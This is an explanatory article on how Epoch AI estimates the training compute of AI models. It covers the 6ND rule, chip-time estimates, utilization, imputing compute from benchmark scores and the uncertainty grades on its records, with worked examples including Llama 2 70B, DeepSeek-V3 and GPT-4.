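# How Epoch AI estimates the training compute of frontier AI models, and how uncertain the estimates are

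## Training compute and Epoch AI's database

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare the scale of models from different companies and decades. Developers of the largest models rarely publish this figure, so most available figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains the largest public collection of these estimates in a database that covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present.

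### What the number counts

A model is in practice a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for them. During training, a language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The calculation from input to prediction is called the forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error so that the training software can adjust it.

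These two passes account for nearly all the arithmetic. The forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb usually written 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as its running example. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

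Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. People often write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, which has caused much confusion. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has an advertised peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. A single A100 running at that speed would need about 85 years to train the model. Epoch's record lists 1,000 chips and 1,728 hours, or 72 days, which is more than twice the total chip time that the peak speed implies. Real runs always fall short of the peak because memory and network connections cannot supply data to the chips fast enough. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilization.

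Training usually has more than one stage. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and skills through methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Which of these stages count toward "training compute" is partly a matter of convention.

### Why outsiders want it

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez argued in May 2018 that algorithms, data and computing power together drive progress in AI, and that only computing power is easy to measure. Later papers cite their OpenAI analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, as *AI and Compute*. They argued for tracking the compute used to train a single model, which they thought was more likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data center.

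Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 600 times the compute used for Llama 2 70B. Larger runs may well exist, since a developer can train a model without publishing anything that could be used to estimate its compute.

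Epoch AI also uses training compute to estimate cost. It divides a model's training FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplies by the chip's hourly price. For Llama 2 70B, the database gives a cost of about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars, using a related method that adds the run's share of the hardware's purchase price to the cost of energy.

Compute figures also help in judging research. When a new model beats an old one, the gain may come from a better algorithm or just from more compute, and nobody can tell which without the compute figures for both. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* made this argument in an appeal to machine learning researchers that accompanied an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. It also said that reporting compute would help people forecast new capabilities and give regulators something concrete to base rules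 on.

Regulators increasingly use compute cutoffs to pick out models of potential concern, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, using Epoch's notable models as its main dataset. Errors in the database can therefore carry over into forecasts of how many models the rules will cover.

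### Where the methods come from

Amodei and Hernandez had about 15 systems to work with. If a paper described the model in enough detail, they counted the operations in one pass and multiplied by the number of passes. If it did not, they estimated compute from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33% for graphics processors (GPUs). They confirmed most of the figures with the papers' authors and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of their series, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.) They found that the compute of the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959, but for those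 older systems OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

Epoch grew out of an attempt to track AI progress more systematically. In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Jaime Sevilla recalled being frustrated by how unquantitative discussion of AI progress was. He and Pablo Villalobos started recording, for about a hundred important machine learning papers, the size of each model and the resources used to train it.

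Lennart Heim's four-part series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) approaches the same subject from the hardware side. An appendix explains why the speeds on chip datasheets mislead. It covers the gap between peak and real performance, the effect of shorter number formats, and the confusion over whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. It also announces a forthcoming piece on how to estimate training compute.

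Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, published in January 2022 by Sevilla, Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, keeps OpenAI's two methods and adds the information needed to apply them when a paper leaves out details. It derives the two-to-one ratio between backward and forward passes, tabulates the operations in common types of network layer, and lists typical chip speeds by year for use when a paper doesn't specify the hardware. For more on metrics and utilization, it refers readers to Heim's appendix, which is the clearest sign of Heim's own contribution. The group had hoped to measure compute directly with profilers, software that logs what a chip does, but none they tried could handle training reliably. They instead compared the two methods on a few models where both were possible, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

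A month later, the same five researchers and Villalobos published the first large application, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). They assembled data on 123 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after it. They also saw a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onward, whose training compute doubled roughly every ten months.

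The six-month doubling time is much longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months, although both teams estimated compute in the same way. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to the small samples in earlier work and its assumption of a single trend. Their own split is also open to question, because they first picked out the "large-scale" models by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match. They acknowledge that other interpretations of the data are possible. A growth rate of this kind depends on which models are in the dataset as well as on how accurately each model's compute is estimated, so the rules for inclusion deserve as much attention as the formulas.

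The paper's success turned a volunteer group into an organization, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The paper's six authors were all among the seven founders that *Announcing Epoch* introduced later in 2022.

### What is in the database

When Epoch AI opened its public data hub in June 2024, the collection held just over 800 notable models. Epoch AI's field guide now gives a total of 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable. Much of the apparent growth comes from a change of scope, because the published documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The database has parameter counts for 64% of all its entries and training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38%.

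To get in at all, a model needs reliable documentation, a learning component and an actual training run. To count as notable, it must meet at least one further test from Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
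- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognized benchmark;
- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff.

The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, although it has no paper of its own. It excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system because nobody trained a model. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* is about compute but does not count as notable, because its models were small, it has too few citations, and it did not attempt record results. The citation threshold has also changed. The 2022 study used 1,000, and Epoch AI still gives that figure on the database's main page but gives 5,000 in the documentation.

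Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the narrower label "frontier" for models that were in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as models grow. An earlier version of the main page used the top 5, and the field guide still does, alongside a count of 138 frontier models. Two charts of "frontier" growth may therefore use different definitions. A third group, large-scale models, has a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

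Coverage is uneven by age and field. In a June 2026 count, the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, and Epoch AI considers the data most thorough for language and vision models since 2018. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. Prominent models usually appear within days, but less prominent ones sometimes take months. When a developer releases a family of models, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute.

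The database is usable as evidence because many entries include the calculations behind their figures. The notes for Llama 2 70B give two estimates. The 6ND method gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A calculation from the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported, assuming 40% utilization, gives 7.7 × 10²³, about 8% lower. A reader who thinks 40% is wrong can redo the calculation with another value. Each record also has a grade for how far off its figures might be and a separate field for the method used to obtain the compute figure. That field matters most for models whose compute Epoch has inferred from their test scores, because anyone studying how scores depend on compute has to exclude those entries to avoid circular reasoning.

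### Epoch's counting rules

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the conventions for counting operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers advertise their hardware. A source that counts the pair as one FLOP will report half as much compute for the same training run. Epoch does not adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips process 16-bit numbers faster. For some early systems that worked in whole numbers, the database records integer operations instead of FLOP.

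The main figure includes pretraining, including that of any base model the developer built on. The figure for a model adapted from Llama 2 70B therefore includes the 8 × 10²³ FLOP that Meta used to pretrain Llama. Fine-tuning compute has its own column, which is filled in for only 260 records. The documentation is slightly inconsistent, because the field guide defines the main figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The difference is trivial for a model with light fine-tuning, but it could be large if the developer used a lot of compute for post-training.

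Developers train many versions of a model while they look for good settings, but the database records only the final run. The 2022 guide excludes the trial runs because only the final architecture's training matters for reproducing the result, and because papers seldom report the rest. The second reason, a practical one, is probably the stronger. Because trial runs are excluded, a compute figure in the database is a poor guide to what a company spent on research to reach that model.

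When sources allow more than one way to estimate training compute, Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure first, then a count of operations, then an estimate from hardware and training time. The hardware method ranks below counting because it normally requires a guess at utilization. Only 63 of the 3,731 records contain a value for the standard measure of utilization. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, and the January 2022 guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) states that the team often assumed 10%. Assuming 30% instead of 10% triples the estimate for the same chips running for the same time.

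## Counting operations and counting chip time

Counting operations requires only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The hardware method requires the type of chip, the chip-hours and a value for utilization.

### Deriving the 6ND rule

The forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, because most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. When a token passes through a matrix, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter.

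The backward pass does two calculations of the same size in each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the training software uses to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer uses in its own backward pass. Together they take about 4N operations per token. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because the software does it only once per batch of tokens. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide, the backward pass of a network's first layer takes only as many operations as its forward pass, because there is no earlier layer to pass anything back to.

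For D training tokens, the total is therefore:

Training compute ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

D includes repeats. A developer who runs a dataset of one trillion tokens through the model twice has trained on two trillion.

### A worked example: the 2017 Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The original transformer was a translation system with six encoder layers to process the source sentence and six decoder layers to generate the translation. Epoch AI uses the larger of its two main versions to show how to count operations layer by layer.

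In Epoch's count, each encoder-decoder pair has three attention blocks at 2.6 million FLOP per token each and two feed-forward blocks at 17 million each. The six pairs total about 250 million. The final layer, which scores every token in a vocabulary of 30,000 as a possible next token, adds 61 million, which brings the forward pass to 310 million FLOP per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Tripling the forward pass to include the backward pass gives 310 million × 3 × 7.5 billion, or about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

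The model has 213 million parameters, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 37% more than the layer count. Epoch attributes the difference to the embedding tables. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the right row, so the table adds parameters but no multiplications. Epoch counts 62 million parameters in two such tables, and without them 6ND gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, close to the layer count.

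The point about embeddings is right, but the example misdescribes this model. Vaswani and colleagues used a single table for both the embeddings and the final layer, and the final layer does multiply by it. Epoch's example also gives the attention blocks inputs 64 numbers wide instead of 1,024, which makes the operation count for each block about three times too low. These two errors are easy to miss because they roughly cancel in the parameter total, which matches the published 213 million, but they don't cancel in the operation count. Correcting both gives 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations with Epoch's vocabulary, or 9.7 × 10¹⁸ with the 37,000 tokens in the original paper. Plain 6ND is therefore about right for this model, and 7.0 × 10¹⁸ is roughly a quarter too low.

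Embeddings matter less in larger models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) calls their contribution minimal at large scale. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) runs speed tests on an 8-billion-parameter model in which the embeddings left out of the count hold 525 million parameters, or 6.5% of the total.

Encoder-decoder models also need a correction to 6ND, because each token goes through only one half of the model and so uses about half the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), makes this correction for T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. It lists 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half of what 6ND would give.

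### Where the rule needs correcting

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a single token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. Using the total for N would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18.

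Attention causes a smaller error that grows with the length of the text. The model compares each token with other tokens in the same text. These comparisons multiply values computed from the text and don't use parameters, so an estimate based on N omits them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the number of operations for a standard transformer layer. For a text of s tokens and a model of width h, the comparisons add s/(6h) times the operations that the parameters require, so the two amounts are equal when s = 6h.

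The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter model just mentioned, which has a width of 4,096 and trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 12.9 billion FLOP per token to the 45 billion from the parameters, for a total 20% above 6N. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, the same formula would give attention more than four times as much compute as the parameters. These formulas assume that the model compares every token with every other. A model that predicts text from left to right only needs to compare each token with earlier ones, which halves the figure, and developers can reduce it further by preventing comparisons between separate documents in the same sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of pretraining compute when documents are separated this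 way.

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, reuse each parameter at many positions in the image, so Epoch counts connections instead of parameters. The convolution formula in its current documentation is wrong. It uses H²W², where H and W are the image's height and width, but the standard count uses K²HW, where K is the filter's width. The table in the 2022 guide now has the standard formula, but the guide's worked example still gives 1.0 × 10¹² FLOP for a layer that needs about 1.6 × 10⁸. These errors don't affect estimates for transformers.

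### Counting chip time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilization, 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

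Epoch had to guess two of those inputs, the utilization and the numerical precision, because OpenAI didn't give them. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company trained the model in 2020. The V100's peak speed for 32-bit numbers is about an eighth as high, so assuming 32-bit numbers would have given about 1.0 × 10²¹. The number format is also missing for MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100, and Epoch puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

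Epoch AI now has a fixed procedure for such cases. If a paper or its code gives the number format, Epoch uses that. Otherwise it assumes 16-bit numbers on the chip's tensor cores (circuits built for matrix multiplication) if the chip has them, and slower formats on older chips. The 2022 guide left more to judgment, suggesting 32-bit numbers for most work before 2019 and 16-bit for large corporate models. Its authors asked a few PhD students whether they optimized their training runs, and most said they didn't.

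Nvidia's datasheets also list a higher peak performance for sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. According to the 2022 guide, that number is relevant only to running finished models. Using it for training would inflate the estimate.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

Chips wait for data from memory, and when thousands of them train a model together, they also wait for one another's results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the communication overhead at 10–15% for one common way of splitting a model across 64 chips. Splitting the layers into four successive stages leaves chips idle for another 15–25% of the time, because the later stages cannot start until they receive results from the earlier ones.

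Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that they can move more data through memory for the same amount of useful arithmetic, and expresses the result as a ratio of chip-hours:

H(MoE) / H(dense) = [F(MoE) / F(dense)] × [R(dense) / R(MoE)]

Training a model to a given quality takes F/R chip-hours, where F is the FLOP needed and R is the useful FLOP completed per chip-hour. If a mixture-of-experts model needs half as many operations as a dense model but runs at half the useful speed, it takes the same number of chip-hours. An outsider who sees only the chip-hours and assumes a dense model's utilization would overestimate the mixture-of-experts model's compute by a factor of two.

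The 2022 guide's figures of 30% for language models and 40% for other networks were based on mixed evidence. Epoch's own tests of image networks on single chips gave 30–75%, published figures for large Google and OpenAI models ranged from 25% to 56.5%, and the Megatron-LM work reported 43–52%. The Megatron-LM range isn't quite comparable with the rest of the method because its formula counts repeated work. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results and ran the forward pass again to recover them. Excluding that repeated work lowers the range to 32–39%. Model FLOP utilization, the usual measure today, also excludes it.

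According to Epoch's current documentation, utilization is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Among the 22 frontier models for which Epoch had figures, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch considers the data poor and the evidence weak. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites 48% for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

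Two reports from 2026 give figures below the 30–50% range. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open language model whose main training phase averaged about 21%, with peaks of 31%, and whose mid-training phase averaged only 8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Applying 30% to Beam's chip-hours would overstate its compute by two-thirds, and applying 50% would nearly triple it. The biggest laboratories may well do better because they have more engineers to work on the problem. But the range looks too narrow to cover any given developer in 2026, especially one training a mixture-of-experts model on new hardware.

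### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to use both methods. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on all the data would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the disclosed total.

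The H800's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and about twice that in FP8, an 8-bit format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's count, with attention | 250 billion per token × 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip time, BF16 peak | 30% utilization (assumed) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
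| Chip time, BF16 peak | 38.9% utilization (measured) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip time, FP8 peak | 30% utilization (assumed) | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

Assuming the standard 30% utilization, the chip-time estimate is 14% below 6ND with the BF16 peak and 73% above it with the FP8 peak. The FP8 peak gives the worse estimate even though DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8. Real runs don't double their speed when the datasheet peak doubles, because memory and network delays remain and some of the work stays in higher precision.

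Zhao and colleagues calculate their 38.9% utilization against the BF16 peak. Against the FP8 peak, the same run's utilization would be about 19%. Combining the published 38.9% with the FP8 peak would give 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the right figure. A utilization rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak it is based on, and papers use different peaks. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for the precision in use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides by the BF16 peak even for 4-bit training, and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

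The exact match between DeepSeek's own count and the measured chip-time figure is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both figures use the same count of operations per token. The 38.9% utilization comes from multiplying training speed by that count, which includes only attention comparisons with earlier tokens. If the count included the whole attention grid, as some software does, utilization would be 43.7% and the total would be about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

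### How well the two methods agree

The 1.7-times limit from Epoch AI's 2022 comparison is reassuring about the formulas, but it comes from models whose developers published the architecture, data, hardware and training time. It doesn't show how far off an estimate will be when the parameter count or the number of chips is itself a guess. Cottier and colleagues needed chip-hours for many less well documented models, and they treated that input alone as uncertain by a factor of three.

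A limit of 1.7 is also loose enough for real mistakes to go unnoticed. Assuming 50% utilization instead of 30% changes an estimate by a factor of 1.7, and the 6ND and FP8 estimates for DeepSeek-V3 differ by the same factor. When the two methods disagree by that much, the operation count is usually more reliable, provided the developer disclosed the parameter and token counts.

### Reinforcement learning

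Both methods get harder to apply after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model toward the better ones. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N, for a total of 8N. If the developer throws away half the generated text, the total rises to 10N per token used for training. An outsider would need to know how much text the model generated and how much the developer kept, and papers rarely give both.

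Chip time is less reliable here too, because generation leaves much of the chips' computing capacity unused. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model writing one token at a time does very little arithmetic each time it reads its parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Processing many answers at once helps, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* points out that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model sees perhaps an eighth to a thirty-second of the tokens, so the batches have to be much larger to keep the chips busy.

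The few published figures are hard to reconcile. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Epoch estimated that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 100,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a sister model. That much chip time allows only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the full BF16 peak, and about 7 × 10²² at 20% utilization. The two models were trained separately, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But unless R1 needed far more chip time than R1-Zero, Epoch's estimate was probably several times too high.

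## Models whose developers disclose little

Developers of the leading models now usually withhold the parameter count, the token count and the hardware, so Epoch AI has to estimate compute from leaks, prices, executives' remarks and test scores. Some developers say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, which Epoch AI notes could mean a wide range of values.

### GPT-4 and a single leak

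OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, data and hardware. On its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the training hardware and duration. Both inputs are secondhand. They come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, which reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization. The middle of those ranges gives:

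25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

SemiAnalysis also reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 280 billion active parameters, and that OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, which is also 2.2 × 10²⁵.

The two calculations aren't independent, so they could both be wrong if SemiAnalysis's sources were wrong about GPT-4. If someone derived the utilization figure from the parameter and token counts, the two methods would agree automatically, as they did for DeepSeek-V3. The agreement shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, which is mild evidence against a careless invention. An independent check would need a separate source for at least one of the calculations.

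Errors in the GPT-4 figure also affect other entries. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch's GPT-4 estimate. Epoch instead lists 1.0 × 10²⁵ because it assumes the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. Epoch also cites a similarity to GPT-4 in its entry for Claude 3 Opus.

### Inferring compute from test scores

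When there is no usable leak, Epoch can infer a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method, called benchmark imputation, relies on the fact that models trained with more compute tend to score higher. It has four main steps.

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates score to the logarithm of compute.
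3. Read the curve backwards for the closed model, from its score to the compute that would normally produce that score.
4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

In its simplest form, with scores between 0 and 1 and compute C, the curve and its inverse are:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

log C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The constants a and b set the curve's steepness and position. A one-point difference in score changes the compute estimate about five times as much at 95% as at 50%, so scores on a nearly solved benchmark are weak evidence of training compute.

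Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen-2, close to the true 3.0 × 10²⁴, but 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, more than four times the true 1.0 × 10²⁴.

That average is probably too optimistic for closed models. The test can only include models whose compute is known, and Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of the published examples above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch acknowledges that closed models are also likely to be more efficient than the models used to fit the curves. An efficient model gets a higher score from the same compute, so the method overestimates its compute. Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which reduces this bias but can't remove it.

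Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about four, which gives some idea of the possible error. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, the middle of those ranges implies about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware inputs are also rough, but they come from different evidence, so this disagreement is more informative than the agreement over GPT-4.

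Epoch doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that new post-training techniques can achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore overestimate the compute used to train reasoning models.

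Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to pretraining compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this measure doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902). But GPT-4.5 also scores lower on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (137 against 149). Anyone who inferred pretraining compute from the index would probably rank the two models in the wrong order.

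### Why imputed values can't be used to study scores

Suppose a developer finds a better algorithm and needs only 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score that normally takes 4 × 10²⁵. Imputing compute from the score would give 4 × 10²⁵. A chart of scores against compute would then place the model exactly on the old curve, and the fourfold gain in efficiency would not show. With many such entries, compute would seem to predict scores better than it does, and algorithms would seem to improve more slowly than they do. For this reason, Epoch AI tells researchers to leave these values out.

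### An estimate for Claude Opus 4

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It bases this estimate on smaller Claude models. It thinks Anthropic probably used 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version. Opus 4 is a larger model, so it almost certainly took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

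The reported training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the starting point some support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model had cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. The step up to Opus 4 has much less support, because no public information shows how much larger the run was. Epoch's chosen value is also in the upper part of its range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 × 10²⁶.

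### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI gives each graded record in the database one of three labels, each defined by a 90% range. The true value should be within a factor of about 3 either way for a Confident record, 10 for a Likely one and 31 for a Speculative one. An estimate from known hardware with an assumed utilization of 30–50% normally counts as Confident, but not knowing the number format can lower the grade to Likely. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a Speculative record, because the information about its hardware and training time is secondhand.

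The grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects whichever recorded value is least certain. A model whose developer reported its compute exactly could still be graded Speculative if Epoch had to guess the size of its dataset, so the grade can understate how certain the compute figure is. It also differs from the labels on Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where GPT-4 is "low-precision" and "speculative" is a separate category for less certain estimates.

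The ranges can be turned into probabilities. Assume that errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. The three grades correspond to about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 powers of ten, so their standard deviations are about 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 powers of ten. For a model with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chances are:

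| Grade | True value above 10²⁵ | True value above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 99% | 16% |
| Likely | 87% | 31% |
| Speculative | 78% | 37% |

The 10²⁶ threshold is twice the estimate, or 0.30 powers of ten above it. For the Likely grade, that is 0.5 standard deviations, which under a bell curve gives a 31% chance that the model is above the threshold. A weaker grade lowers the probability that the model is above the lower threshold and raises the probability that it is above the higher one.

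These probabilities assume that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If Epoch's estimates for this kind of model tended to be twice the true figure, the chance that a Likely record exceeds 10²⁶ would fall from 31% to 16%.

### The missing models

Many models have no training compute estimate. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (December 2026), by Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler of Our World in Data, calls on AI companies to publish their training compute. Our World in Data charts Epoch's figures for notable models. Most of the points on the chart are Epoch's indirect estimates, which the piece warns can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That warning fits the records Epoch grades Speculative but is too pessimistic for the rest.

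The bigger problem is that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't even roughly estimate their training compute, according to Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026). Most of the missing models are frontier models. None of the leading models on the paper's timeline has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has any estimate.

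Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concluded that including models without a compute value would change its projections relatively little. It counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a compute value. The number with a value had been growing by 18% a year, against 12% for all notable base models, so extending both trends gave 140 out of 155 by 2030. The conclusion may hold for the total count, but the projection considers only how many models lack a value, and the models now missing one are those that determine where the frontier is.

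### What errors and gaps do to trend lines

Rough estimates can still give a useful growth rate, because independent errors largely cancel when a trend uses many models. If 50 models were spread evenly over six years, each estimate had an independent error of the Likely size, and compute really grew fivefold a year, the measured growth rate would usually fall between about 4.1 and 6.0 times a year.

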